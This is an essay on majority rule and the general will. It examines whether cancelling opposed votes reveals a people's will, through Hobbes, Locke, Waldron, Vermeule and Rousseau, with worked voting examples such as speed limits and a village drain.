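# Majority rule and the general will: whether cancelling opposed votes reveals what a people wants

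## Opinions, votes and majorities: the terms of the question

Majority rule means settling a question by counting votes and adopting whatever more than half of the voters support. Parliaments, committees and referendums commonly work this way. Suppose that a town of 100 voters votes on whether to raise the speed limit on its main road, and that 60 vote yes and 40 vote no. The 40 no votes cancel 40 of the yes votes, 20 yes votes remain, and the town raises the limit.

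Those 20 votes can be read in three ways. On the most modest reading, they represent only a decision. The town had to choose between two options and had agreed beforehand to count votes, and one side won. Another reading treats the votes as evidence about a fact, such as whether a higher limit would really serve the town, much as a jury's votes are evidence about guilt. The boldest reading is that the town as a body has a will of its own and that the remainder reveals it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave this idea its classic form in 1762, when he described the general will (the will of the citizens as a body, directed at their common interest) as the sum of the differences that remain once opposed private wills have cancelled out.

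The example raises two questions, whether cancelling opposed votes reveals anything beyond the count and what the 60 may do to the 40. Writers from James Madison in 1787 to John Stuart Mill in 1861 discussed the danger in the second as the tyranny of the majority, in which a majority uses its votes or social pressure to override the rights or important interests of a minority.

### The count

In social choice theory, the formal study of how groups decide, procedures like the town's are called aggregation rules. An aggregation rule is a fixed method that turns several people's opinions or preferences into one collective result. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a vote for the first of two options has the value 1, a vote for the second −1, and an abstention 0. Majority rule adds up these values. The first option wins if the sum is above zero,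 the second wins if it is below zero, and the two tie if it is exactly zero.

That sum is the net vote, the number of votes for a proposal minus the number against it. The French mathematician Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, likewise describes majority voting as a single algebraic addition followed by a check of the sign. Simple majority rule uses only the sign. A vote of 60 to 40 and a vote of 510 to 490 both leave a net vote of 20, though the winning share is 60% in the first and 51% in the second. That difference does not matter to people who only want a decision, but people who take the votes as evidence need an argument for treating the two results alike.

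Other rules could produce different results from the same ballots. A two-thirds requirement would leave the limit where it is, because 60 out of 100 falls short. A weighted rule might give two votes to everyone who lives on the road, and a dictatorship would follow one particular voter and ignore the other 99. Even a tiny group has many possible rules. Three voters who must each say yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and if each combination may lead to yes, no or a tie, there are 3^8, or 6,561, possible rules. Majority rule is one of them, and it needs a justification like any other.

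A majority is more than half of the votes. A plurality is more votes than any rival has, which may be fewer than half. The two are the same when there are only two options and no tie, but they can differ when there are more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which candidate A has a plurality, with 8 first places, but a majority, the other 13 voters, rank A last.

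Usage varies. British newspapers also call the winner's lead over the runner-up a "majority", and Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who first analysed these problems in depth, wrote *pluralité* where, as Guilbaud points out, modern writers would use "majority". Abstentions also cause confusion. If 45 members of a club of 100 vote yes, 35 vote no and 20 abstain, the proposal has a majority of the votes cast and a net vote of 10, but most of the club did not vote for it.

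### Contradictory and contrary opinions

Cancelling worked cleanly in the town because "raise the limit" and "do not raise it" are contradictory opinions, so exactly one of them must be true. A proposal is neither true nor false, so "raise the limit" is short here for a statement such as "raising the limit is the best course". Contrary opinions cannot both be true either, but they can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both black all over and white all over, but it can be brown. The distinction is Aristotle's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* traces its history in logic textbooks. The encyclopedia's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes his explanation that nothing lies between two contradictories, while something may lie between contraries.

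Suppose the same 100 people, with their opinions unchanged, choose among three speed limits. The 40 who voted against raising the limit choose to keep it at 30 km/h. Of the 60 who voted to raise it, 35 choose 40 km/h and 25 choose 50 km/h. Under plurality rule, the town keeps the 30 km/h limit, which leads by five votes, even though 60 of the 100 voters want a higher one.

"Set the limit at 30 km/h" and "set it at 50" are contraries, since both are mistaken if the best limit is 40, or 45, which was not on the ballot. In a medieval formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the logician Peter of Spain, a contrary entails the denial of the other, but the denial does not entail the contrary. So a vote for 30 is a vote against 50, but a vote against 50 is not necessarily a vote for 30. With contradictories, the inference runs in both directions. A no can then be counted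 as −1 and subtracted, because rejecting one course means supporting the only other one. Among three limits, a vote for 30 and a vote for 50 do not cancel out like this, and each also changes the position of the 40 km/h option.

One can still compute a net vote for each limit by putting each to the town as a separate yes/no question. If all voters reject every limit except their favourite, the net votes are as follows.

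| Limit | Votes for | Votes against | Net vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 40 km/h | 35 | 65 | −30 |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 75 | −50 |

All three fail, although the road must have some limit. Comparing the limits in pairs gives yet another result. The 25 people who want 50 km/h would presumably prefer 40 to 30, so 40 km/h would beat 30 km/h by 60 votes to 40. The 40 people who want 30 km/h would presumably prefer 40 to 50, so 40 km/h would beat 50 km/h by 75 votes to 25. The 40 km/h limit, which came second on the three-way ballot, would therefore beat both of the others. But this result rests on a guess about second choices, which a ballot with room for a single cross does not record. We cannot even make a plausible guess about how the 35 supporters of 40 km/h would divide between 30 and 50.

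Guilbaud explains the underlying difficulty in terms of discontent. If A receives 60% of the votes against B, then 40% are discontented, and the option that satisfies the most people also disappoints the fewest. With three options, voters can be dissatisfied in several ways, and the option that satisfies the most people may not be the one that disappoints the fewest. A voter for A may fear B more than C, or C more than B, but the vote is counted the same either way. Guilbaud quotes the French mathematician Lacroix, who remarked in 1816 that even those who only want to follow the wish of the greater number will find it very hard to determine what that wish is.

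The problem remains with yes/no questions. Voters in the town's first ballot were also divided between 40 and 50 km/h, but had no way to express it. The no side might have been divided too, between people content with 30 km/h and people who wanted 20. A net 20 votes for raising the limit is a net vote against 30 km/h, but not for any particular alternative.

Three options also give voters a reason to misreport their opinions. If six of the 25 who want 50 km/h vote for 40 km/h instead, 40 km/h wins by 41 votes to 40, with 19 left for 50 km/h, and the six get a result they prefer to the old limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such strategic votes from sincere ones, which reflect what the voter thinks of the options. Under simple majority rule with two options, voters no longer have this reason to misreport, because a vote for the option they like less can only help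 it win.

### Preference and judgement

Even a sincere vote on a yes/no question can express either a preference, which is what the voter wants, or a judgement, which is what the voter thinks is true or good for all. A commuter may vote for a higher speed limit because she wants to get home sooner. Her neighbour, who does not drive, may cast an identical vote because he thinks the time saved outweighs the added danger for the town as a whole.

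In *Unveiling the Vote*, an article against the secret ballot, Brennan and Pettit base two ideals of voting on this difference. Under the preference ideal, people vote according to their overall ranking of the options, the one they would act on if the choice were theirs alone. This ranking may include public concerns, though Brennan and Pettit expect private interests to dominate it. Under the judgement ideal, people rank the options only by what is best for everyone, with no special weight for themselves or those close to them. Brennan and Pettit find this ideal in Mill, who wrote that many electors have "two sets of preferences - those on private and those on public grounds", and who thought that a voter, like a juryman, should not consult his own wishes.

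What cancelling opposed votes achieves depends on whether they express preferences or judgements. Brennan and Pettit observe that two people with different preferences need not think each other mistaken, whereas two people who express different judgements must each believe that one of them is wrong. Suppose the commuter's yes offsets the no of a man whose children cross the road to school. If both votes are preferences, cancelling them removes no error. The two interests are real and still conflict, and the most one can hope for from the count is a reasonable compromise between all the interests in town. If both votes are judgements on the yes/no question, one of them is wrong, and it at least makes sense to hope that counting many such votes will cancel out the errors. That hope is weaker on the three-way ballot, because a voter for 30 and a voter for 50 may both be wrong.

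The distinction may often make little practical difference, since most people probably believe that what suits them is good for the town. Brennan and Pettit also mention a version of the judgement ideal in which a voter judges that the best results for all come when everybody votes for his or her own interest, and so votes selfishly on public-spirited grounds. But when the two motives favour different votes, we can't answer either question from the count. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff constructed such a case in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), and Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells it.

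Suppose 100 voters must choose between two policies. Policy A is in the interest of 40 of them, and policy B is in the interest of the other 60. In each camp, a fifth of the voters believe that A serves the common good and the rest believe that B does. If everyone votes by interest, B wins by 60 to 40. If everyone votes by judgement, B wins by 80 to 20. But if the 40 vote by interest and the 60 vote by judgement, A receives 40 votes from the first camp and 12 from the second. It wins by 52 to 48, although it benefits only a minority and only 20 voters believe it serves the common good. This division of motives is artificial, and a real electorate would seldom produce so clear a reversal. Still, the example shows that the result of a majority vote may reflect neither the majority's interest nor its opinion about the common good, even when every voter is sincere and every vote is counted correctly.

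Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) developed a statistical method for separating voters' preferences from their judgements about the common good. In their model, voters care both about policies that divide them and about a common good, defined as a payoff that moves everyone's welfare in the same direction, though nobody is certain which direction that is. They applied the method to California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 and estimated that 74% of voters gave significant weight to the common good. The estimate depends on the model, since ballots don't record voters' reasons. If it is even roughly right, actual vote counts combine preferences and judgements.

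*The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* separates the question of why people vote as they do from the question of what a theory of democracy should take a vote to be. It rejects six ways of understanding votes as preferences and argues for reading them as statements about the common interest. This position is coherent, but it does not establish whether those statements are good evidence, which still depends on what voters had in mind.

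### Intensity

An equal vote also leaves out intensity, or how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose the 60 who want a higher speed limit would each save half a minute a day and hardly care, while the 40 opponents live along the road and dread the traffic. The net vote is still 20 in favour. If one could score a mild preference as 1 and a strong one as 3, the supporters would have 60 points and the opponents 120, so the opponents would win.

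People have long disputed whether anyone is entitled to do that sum, which assumes that one person's 3 can be compared with another person's 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people have no meaning. Amartya Sen, also an economist, argued that ranking outcomes by how good they are for society may require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doing without them is easier to justify for a voting method than for an evaluation of welfare. Some ballots do ask voters how strongly they feel, but a resident who minds the traffic a little then has an incentive to claim that she minds it a great deal.

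## Hobbes and Locke, 1651–1690: opposed votes that destroy each other

Thomas Hobbes gave an early and very literal version of the idea that opposed votes cancel. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wanted to explain how a crowd of people with different wills can act as one. England had just fought a civil war and executed its king, and he thought that only a sovereign with undivided authority could prevent another civil war. John Locke returned to the question in his *Second Treatise of Government*, published in late 1689 but dated 1690. He compared a political community to a physical body that moves where the greater force carries it.

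### One voice for an assembly

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a multitude is by nature many and not one. It becomes one person only when a single representative speaks and acts for it with each member's individual consent. Each member then owns what the representative does, as if he had done it himself. The unity lies in the representative, and the members may go on disagreeing with one another.

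Hobbes allowed the representative to be an assembly, which has many voices, instead of a king, who has one. The voice of the greater number, he wrote, must then count as the voice of them all. If the smaller number says yes and the greater says no, there will be "negatives more than enough to destroy the affirmatives". The negatives left over, "standing uncontradicted", are the only voice the assembly has. For example, if an assembly rejects a tax by 60 votes to 40, its voice is the 20 surplus noes.

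Hobbes starts from the assembly's need for one voice, since an assembly that says both yes and no to the same question has given no answer. Each yes therefore destroys a no, and the surplus votes become the answer because they are the only ones left. This does not imply that the majority is wiser than the minority.

Hobbes then considered ties, which leave no surplus. In an assembly with an even number of members, the "contradictory voices" are often equal, and the assembly is then mute and cannot act. Yet a tie sometimes settles the matter. If a court divides equally on whether to condemn a man, he goes free, because not condemning him absolves him, though Hobbes denied that not absolving a man condemns him. Similarly, if the votes are equal on whether to carry something out now or later, it is postponed.

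Hobbes gets this asymmetry from a rule of procedure, under which the court must act to condemn a man but not to release him. Logic alone cannot produce it, because if a court must either condemn or absolve, failing to do either one amounts to doing the other. So even when a question has only two contradictory answers, something other than the votes has to determine what a tie means.

### What the cancelling presupposes

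Hobbes's argument depends on his example having one question and two contradictory answers. Suppose a court of twelve judges has condemned the man and must now sentence him. Five judges call for death, four for banishment and three for a fine. Setting the four against the five leaves one vote for death, but that vote is still contradicted, because the three judges who want a fine also reject death. Like the town's three speed limits, the sentences are contraries, so a vote for one does not destroy a vote for another.

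Counting a vote for one sentence as a vote against the other two does not help, because all three sentences then fail, as the speed limits did. The remaining negative votes rule out each sentence without settling how to punish a man the court has already condemned.

This difficulty arises only when no option has more than half of the votes. If seven of the twelve judges wanted death, they would outnumber the other five even if those five agreed among themselves. Hobbes's phrase "the greater number" does not make this condition explicit. The original heading of the passage, which the course reader *Week 2* reprints, refers to many men made one "by plurality of voyces". Hobbes may well have meant a majority, as Condorcet later did by *pluralité*. If he meant a plurality in the modern sense, death would win with five votes out of twelve, and the cancelling argument would not support that result.

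The subtraction also assumes that votes have equal weight, so that one no destroys exactly one yes. Chapter 16 contains no argument for this, but it does describe a body of three or more members who each have a veto, where a single no destroys any number of yeses. Hobbes denied that such a body is a representative, since it would often be mute in matters of the greatest consequence, above all in war. This is a good reason to avoid vetoes in a government that has to act quickly, but it doesn't justify giving every vote the same weight, because an assembly whose senior members had two votes each would reach decisions just as readily.

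### Whose voice the remainder is

Even if 40 yeses cancel exactly 40 noes, that does not explain why the 20 noes left over should count as the voice of the 40 members who said yes. Wadle bases an objection on this gap in *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan*. If a majority were enough to unite an assembly, it would also be enough to unite the whole multitude. Hobbes cannot reply that the method works only for small bodies, because he accepted democracy, in which the assembly includes everyone. Every multitude would then already be a democracy and would not need a sovereign to unite it.

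Hobbes had political reasons to resist this conclusion. Wadle follows the historian Quentin Skinner, who reads *Leviathan* as a reply to the parliamentary writers of the civil war. Those writers held that the people, as one body, had given the king his power and could therefore restrict it or take it back. In Hobbes's covenant, subjects make promises to one another, not to the sovereign, so no prior body can accuse him of breaking an agreement. A majority that automatically spoke for the people would bring that body back.

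The assembly therefore seems to need a representative of its own. If that representative is another assembly, the problem repeats, and if it is one man, he is the real ruler. Wadle proposes that a decision procedure, such as majority voting, can represent the assembly. Every member must authorise the procedure, recognise the others as entitled to vote, learn how the votes fell, and undertake to act on the result. The same inputs must always give the same result, though a coin toss that breaks a tie can count as an input. Because the members could unanimously agree to replace the procedure, Wadle concludes that it is still the assembly, and not its voting rule, that represents the wider people.

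The first of these conditions has good textual support. In *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes wrote that each member of a crowd must agree with the others that "the wish of the majority shall be taken as the will of all". Wadle uses an example to show why the condition matters. Twelve friends go out to buy honey for a tea party, and seven prefer clover honey while five prefer mesquite. The beekeeper has too much mesquite and wants them to buy it. If a majority were enough to unite any collection of people, the twelve friends and the beekeeper would form a body of thirteen that prefers clover by seven to six. Nobody would say this, because the beekeeper never agreed to settle anything by voting with them. Without the requirement of agreement, any seven people who share an opinion would speak for every group of up to thirteen that contains them.

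This repair is convincing, but it gives cancelling a much smaller role in the argument. A two-thirds rule or a weighted vote would also give the assembly a voice if every member had authorised it, and Wadle accepts that the point extends to other procedures. The minority is bound because it agreed to the rule earlier. Wadle treats majority voting as Hobbes's default where nobody has authorised anything else, and the cancelling argument can at most explain why it should be the default.

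Wadle's honey example contains contrary votes, though Wadle does not discuss them. The friends could instead buy acacia honey or jam, so a vote for clover cancels a vote for mesquite only because they have already agreed to buy one of the two. The members of an assembly therefore have to agree on the list of options as well as on the rule, and whoever draws up the list has power over the result that subtracting votes will not reveal.

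### Locke's greater force

Locke put unanimous consent at the start of his argument. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise*, any number of men may agree to form a community, since this leaves everyone else as free as before. Once they have done so, the majority has a right to "act and conclude the rest", that is, to bind them. Section 96 explains why. The blog post *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule* reprints the central passage, which runs as follows in outline:

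- By the consent of every individual, the members have made the community one body with the power to act as one.
- Only the consent of its individual members moves such a body.
- One body must move one way.
- It must therefore go where "the greater force carries it, which is the consent of the majority".

In sections 97 and 98, Locke added a practical argument. A promise to join a community would mean nothing if each member were bound only by the decisions he liked. Nor could the community wait for everybody to agree, since illness and business keep some people away from any assembly and those who attend have conflicting opinions and interests. A body that required unanimity would fall apart almost as soon as it formed. In section 99, however, Locke let the founders expressly agree on a number greater than a majority.

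That exception fits the comparison poorly, because people can agree to require a two-thirds vote before their community acts, but no agreement can keep a cart still until two-thirds of the pull is on one side. The comparison also fails for the same kind of question that caused problems for Hobbes's argument. Two opposed forces on a single line behave roughly like votes for and against a proposal, and the larger wins. But if one team pulls the cart north with a force of five and another pulls it east with a force of four, it moves in a direction between the two that neither team chose. In a plurality vote among north, east and a third plan, five votes for north and four for east would send the cart north if the third plan had fewer than five. Even on a single line, a small surplus of force moves the cart more slowly than a large one, whereas a majority of one decides a vote as fully as a larger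 majority does.

By "force" in section 96, Locke could mean numbers, strength or consent. If he meant numbers, he is saying only that the greater number prevails because it is the greater number. If he meant strength, he is predicting who would win a fight, which gives nobody a right to rule, and 40 armed men may well beat 60 unarmed ones. His own gloss, "the consent of the majority", points to consent, as does a book review in La Vie des idées (2018). On this reading, legitimate power rests on the consent of those subject to it, so unanimity would be ideal. Since unanimity is too rare, the majority takes its place, and it has moral force because it expresses the greatest number of consents.

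The consent reading fits the text best, but the consent of 60 people to a law is normally a reason for only those 60 to obey it. To bind the other 40, Locke has to go back to the unanimous agreement that founded the community. The majority then rules because all 100 accepted some way of deciding, and the "greater force" indicates at most which way they accepted if they did not specify one. Locke comes close to saying this in section 96, where he writes that in assemblies where no positive law sets a number, the act of the majority passes for the act of the whole "by the Law of Nature and Reason" (quoted in Waldron 2014, *Five to Four*). Locke's majority rule is thus a default within a unanimous agreement, much as Hobbes's is on Wadle's reading.

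### Waldron's criticism and the attempt at repair

In *The physics of consent*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1999) found it remarkable how little the tradition offers on majority decision: a line in Aristotle, a few lines in *Leviathan*, a page in Locke and some ambiguous comments in Rousseau. He judged none of these remotely satisfactory as a defence, though he thought Hobbes and Locke might provide a starting point for one. In *Five to Four*, an essay on why courts decide by bare majorities, Waldron objected that we have little reason to treat each person's consent as an equal quantity of physical force, as Locke does, and still less to base a moral conclusion on it. Nyirkos, in a chapter on Locke's theory of majority rule, similarly finds that the law of greater force assumes a harmony between what is and what ought to be.

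Waldron's essay also contains an answer to Locke's practical argument, though he directs it at people who defend majority decision in general as efficient. A court could settle every case by tossing a coin, which is quicker and just as decisive. People who find this absurd usually say that a coin ignores the merits of the case or is unfair to the parties. Both replies may be right, but both go beyond Locke's premise that a body must move one way. A defender of majority rule then has to show that counting votes responds to the merits or treats the voters fairly.

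Hamel and Roussin (2014) report that Waldron rebuilds Locke's argument without the physics, starting from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. The argument can then be made in moral terms. Each person's consent matters because nobody may simply impose a decision on a free person, and each consent counts the same because the members are equals. If the group must act and cannot satisfy everyone, following the larger number overrides fewer people than following the smaller.

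This version is stronger than Locke's, but its strength comes from the equality of the members, which the word "force" does not imply. It also compares only two sides, so the twelve judges choosing among three sentences would still be unable to decide. Hamel and Roussin object to it as a reading of Locke. In their view, the majority's power in the *Second Treatise* is legitimate only under moral conditions defined by natural law, which the circumstances of politics do not include. They conclude from a close analysis of the text that none of Locke's arguments justifies majority rule.

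In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron writes that nobody believes just any group may impose a decision on others merely because more people favour it than oppose it. Majority decision makes moral sense only under certain conditions, most obviously free speech and freedom of association. He also gives weight to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that even someone with a vote can hardly be expected to accept majority decisions as legitimate if the rest of the community does not take his interests seriously.

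Such conditions matter most when the majority tolerates a tyrant. Locke affirmed a right to revolt against tyranny, but he held that a minority may exercise it only if most of their fellow citizens agree that the government is a tyranny. Sreenivasan (2024) disagrees, arguing that a minority can be free to revolt whatever the majority thinks, because majority rule has moral force only under certain background conditions. Locke worried less than later liberals about what majorities might do. According to Nyirkos, he believed most people, if not all, would always be rational enough to avoid tyrannical abuses.

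### Counting heads and breaking heads

The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen took force literally. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, his 1873 attack on John Stuart Mill, he called parliamentary government a mild and disguised form of compulsion, in which we agree to try our strength by "counting heads instead of breaking heads". He thought the minority gives way because it knows it is outnumbered, not because it thinks it is wrong. Vermeule (2014), in *The Force of Majority Rule*, connects this view with that of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American Supreme Court justice. Both men thought majority rule could be a constraint that people have to live with, like the weather, whether or not it is desirable.

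Stephen wrote after the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867 had extended the vote, and he saw no use in debating whether it was good or bad that numerical majorities would now finally decide great national questions. Holmes held that the "proximate test of a good government" is whether the dominant power, which need not be a majority, gets its way. Vermeule defends him against a critic who took this to mean that governments should adopt whatever aims meet the least opposition. On Vermeule's reading, Holmes claimed only that resisting a dominant power affects how much is lost along the way but not the final outcome, so institutions should let that power have its way with as little loss as possible.

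The threat of violence is only one source of this force. Vermeule adds that rival groups, each preferring a rule that favours itself, may settle on majority rule as everyone's second choice. Majority rule is also simple, and people who block a majority attract resentment for seeming to think themselves superior. He points out that red deer and Guinea baboons also use majority rule in group decisions, presumably without being persuaded by arguments that it is fair.

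His best example is the United States Senate's vote on Samuel Alito's Supreme Court appointment in January 2006. Forty-two senators voted against him, enough to have blocked the appointment by a filibuster, but they let the vote go ahead. The majority had threatened to change or ignore the filibuster rule, and its demand for an "up-or-down vote" put the minority under political pressure. One case cannot show how strong the effect is in general, and Vermeule admits that nobody can yet measure it with confidence. He also accepts that minorities have ruled by force through most of history, since they may have more money, better weapons or better organisation.

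The argument from strength is therefore a weak justification for majority rule. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has defended a version in which the distribution of votes is a proxy for the outcome of a war, which Waldron calls "pretty threadbare" even for electoral politics. The net vote also means something different under this argument than under majority rule. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg asked whether the threat of violence is more likely to lead to majority rule in small groups or in large ones. Vermeule answers that when the margin is one person, two people will usually beat one, but the extra person will not decide a fight between 1,002 people and 1,001. Under majority rule, the larger side wins completely in both cases.

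## Rousseau, 1762: the general will as the sum of the differences

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held, like Locke, that only unanimous consent can found a political community, but he wanted its members to remain as free under its laws as they had been before. That is possible only if the laws express a will that belongs to each of them, which he called the general will. In one sentence he described how to obtain it from private wills by cancelling. The French verb he used, *s'entre-détruire*, means "to destroy one another", which recalls Hobbes's description of negative votes destroying affirmative ones, though Rousseau was writing about wills rather than votes.

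### The sentence and its conditions

The sentence comes from Book II, chapter 3, *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*. Rousseau begins by claiming that the general will is always right, although the people's deliberations are not always so. He writes that we always want our own good but do not always see it. "Always right" translates *toujours droite*. In *Desire, Decision and Faculty*, MacLean (2011) finds "upright" a sensible alternative to "right", because a people can aim at its own good and still misjudge it. MacLean's example is the North American public of the 1950s, which did not want its children to die of diseases caused by pollution but knew little about the dangers of the pesticide DDT.

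Rousseau distinguishes two things a people might be said to want, the will of all and the general will. The will of all takes private interest into account and is only the sum of private wills, while the general will considers only the common interest. Yet he says that if we remove from the private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains "as the sum of the differences". He gives no example and does not explain what the pluses and minuses measure.

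Rousseau requires that citizens have adequate information and not communicate with one another. Under these conditions, he says, a large number of small differences will always produce the general will. Factions prevent this because their members adopt the faction's will, leaving only as many votes as there are factions. Suppose nine citizens belong to three factions of three. Two factions each favour a law by two to one, and all three members of the other oppose it. If the citizens vote independently, the law fails by five votes to four. If each faction votes as a block, it passes by six to three. When one faction outnumbers everyone else, Rousseau says that only "a single difference" remains and there is no general will.

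Rousseau preferred a state with no partial societies, or factions, as he believed the lawgiver Lycurgus had arranged in Sparta. Failing that, a state should have as many as possible and keep them equal, as he thought Solon had done in Athens and the kings Numa and Servius in Rome. *Pluralism and the General Will* (Oprea, 2019) treats these as two mutually exclusive models. In the Spartan model, public education eliminates pluralism. In the Roman model, the state divides its citizens into many overlapping electoral groups.

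The ban on communication is puzzling, since Rousseau elsewhere expects assemblies to debate. At the end of the first chapter of Book IV, in the translation hosted by the City University of New York, he complains that governments carefully reserve proposing and discussing for their own members. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (Canon, 2022) also cites a later work in which Rousseau distinguishes between deliberating (weighing the pros and cons), giving an opinion with reasons, and voting. Canon suggests that Rousseau meant to stop only the communication needed to trade votes. This seems right, because Rousseau goes straight from the ban to the danger of factions, and citizens who only exchange reasons need not form a faction.

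### Cancelling votes

On the simplest reading of the sentence, each yes vote on a question cancels one no, and the remainder is the general will. This fits the words "pluses and minuses", which could be votes of +1 and −1. It also fits *Voting*, the second chapter of Book IV, where Rousseau writes that "the general will is found by counting votes".

Equating the general will with the net vote fails as an account of *The Social Contract* II.3. Rousseau removes the pluses and minuses from wills, not from votes. If the net vote were always the general will, a selfish majority would express the general will whenever it won, and his distinction between the general will and the will of all would disappear. When one faction dominates, the net vote also goes in its favour, but Rousseau denies that this result is the general will. He also writes of many differences, while a yes/no vote leaves only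 one.

Canon offers a more promising version, in which proposals are defeated one after another. A community needs a turnpike and must decide how to pay for it. Each citizen would like to use the road without paying, but each also favours sharing the cost fairly. Jones proposes that she alone should ride free, and everyone else votes against her. Perez proposes the same for himself and also loses. Once all such proposals have failed, only the wish for a fair division remains.

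The result of a majority vote can depend heavily on the order in which proposals are put. Suppose that the road costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five citizens. If they each pay 20, each gains 10. Exempting Jones would raise the others' payments to 25, so her proposal loses to equal shares by four votes to one. But a proposal to exempt three citizens and charge the other two 50 each would pass by three to two, and the two who pay would be 20 worse off than without the road. Canon accepts that under pure majority rule the first proposal to let most people ride free will win, and he adds that no decision procedure could reliably express the general will that his example describes.

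Rousseau's note to the cancelling sentence supports Canon's version better than anything else in the chapter. In the Standard Ebooks text, he quotes the marquis d'Argenson, a former minister whose unpublished manuscript he admired. D'Argenson had observed that two private interests come to agree by opposing a third. Rousseau adds that all interests come to agree by opposing the interest of each. Everybody but Jones opposes her exemption, and everybody but Perez opposes his. They can all accept whatever is left after these refusals. Rousseau continues that if interests did not differ, people would hardly notice the common interest, because it would meet no obstacle.

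Still, the four votes against Jones outnumber her vote rather than cancel it in Hobbes's sense. Rejecting every private exemption also does not settle how the citizens will share the cost. They could divide it equally, divide it in proportion to income, or charge a toll for each journey, and these plans are contraries.

### Cancelling interests

On another reading, each citizen's will has an element peculiar to that citizen and an element that everyone shares, and the peculiar elements cancel out. Russell (1947), in *History of Western Philosophy*, understood Rousseau this way. If citizens cannot strike bargains with one another, their divergent interests cancel out and leave a resultant that represents their common interest. Russell compared this to gravity, in which the particles of the earth attract us in different directions but the net pull is towards the centre.

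Brian Barry's essay "The Public Interest" (1964) explains the general will through the interests people share as members of the public, without such a balance of forces. *Understanding the General Will* groups his essay with other "rationalistic" readings, including one by W. G. Runciman and Amartya Sen (1965) based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The will of all then resembles the result when everyone refuses, and the general will resembles the result when everyone cooperates. Dobrescu (2010), in *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale*, objects that such readings treat the cancelling only as a metaphor for a good collective choice and do not explain the sum of the differences.

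The Marginal Revolution blog post *Jean-Jacques Rousseau's public opinion theory* (2004) divides public opinion, rather than interests, into a selfish and biased component and one that produces the right policy. Of selfishness and bias, only bias is an error that an opposite error might offset, because a person can have a selfish preference without being mistaken about anything.

The wording of II.3 supports the interest reading well, since the things that cancel are parts of wills and the remainder concerns only the common interest. The first chapter of Book II supports it too. There Rousseau traces the social tie to "the common element in these different interests", in the translation hosted by the City University of New York. But he gives no reason why the private parts should cancel exactly. Canon notes that in *Émile* he even says that what private interests have in common is too slight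 ever to outweigh what opposes them. "Differences" also seems an odd name for what everybody shares. And if the common part is the same in every will, one could find it by examining a single citizen closely, without adding anything up.

### Five farmers and a drain

Even if the private parts cancel, a majority vote may not reveal the common part. Suppose five farmers vote on whether to drain the marsh beside their village. Each would gain 2 from drier air and a better road. The channel would also cut through the fields of three farmers, who would each lose 3, and irrigate the fields of the other two, who would gain 4 and 5. If all five vote according to their total stake, the result is as follows.

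| Farmer | Common part | Private part | Total stake | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −3 | −1 | No |
| B | +2 | −3 | −1 | No |
| C | +2 | −3 | −1 | No |
| D | +2 | +4 | +6 | Yes |
| E | +2 | +5 | +7 | Yes |
| Sum | +10 | 0 | +10 | 2 yes, 3 no |

The private parts sum to zero, so adding the stakes gives 10, which is five times the common part. Yet the farmers reject the drain by three votes to two. Cancelling the two yes votes against two of the noes leaves one no, from a farmer whose private loss outweighs his share of the common gain. Cancelling wills and cancelling votes are therefore different operations, and here they produce opposite results.

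In general, let *c* be the common part and *pᵢ* the private part of citizen *i*'s stake. Each stake is *c* + *pᵢ*, and the stakes of *n* citizens add up to *nc* plus the sum of the private parts. If the private parts sum to zero, only *nc* is left. A vote records only whether each stake is above or below zero. With an odd number of voters, the result therefore depends on the sign of the middle stake (−1 in the village), whereas the sum has the same sign as the average stake (+2).

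The two operations agree when private interests balance differently. If the private parts were −3, −1, 0, +1 and +3, they would still sum to zero, but the stakes would be −1, +1, +2, +3 and +5, and the drain would win by four votes to one. The drain loses the vote when the middle private part is a loss large enough to outweigh the common gain, and Rousseau's sentence does not rule out that case.

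Adding the stakes also goes wrong if the private parts do not sum to zero. Suppose the private part of the channel's effect is −5 for each of three farmers and +1 for each of the other two. The private parts then sum to −13 and the stakes to −3, although the common part is still +2 for everyone. A utilitarian could reasonably reject the drain because it does more harm than good. But the general will, as Rousseau defines it, depends only on the common part, so the drain would be in accordance with it. Adding the stakes also assumes that one farmer's loss of 3 can be compared with another's gain of 4, which Arrow would have denied.

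Rousseau avoids this problem in Book IV by asking citizens to vote on whether a measure is advantageous to the state. If the farmers consider only the common part, the drain passes by five votes to none, since the private parts no longer affect the vote. This makes the sentence about cancelling harder to fit into the rest of the book, because cancelling is unnecessary when citizens vote this way, and when private interests do influence votes, they can defeat the common interest even if they balance perfectly.

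### The infinitesimal reading

Some commentators have dismissed the mathematics. Dobrescu reports that John Plamenatz called it "sheer nonsense" and Bonnie Honig "fuzzy maths". Alexis Philonenko, who wrote on the passage between 1968 and 1986, argued instead that Rousseau had borrowed his terms from the infinitesimal calculus, which works with quantities smaller than any that one can name.

Philonenko explained the general will by analogy with measuring a curve. A curve can be treated as a polygon with infinitely many, infinitely short straight sides. Strictly speaking this is false, since a straight line is not a curve, but the errors cancel out. Philonenko compared the difference between one citizen and another to one of these short sides. The will of all is only a collection of private wills, while the general will is the integral, which combines all the small differences into a whole.

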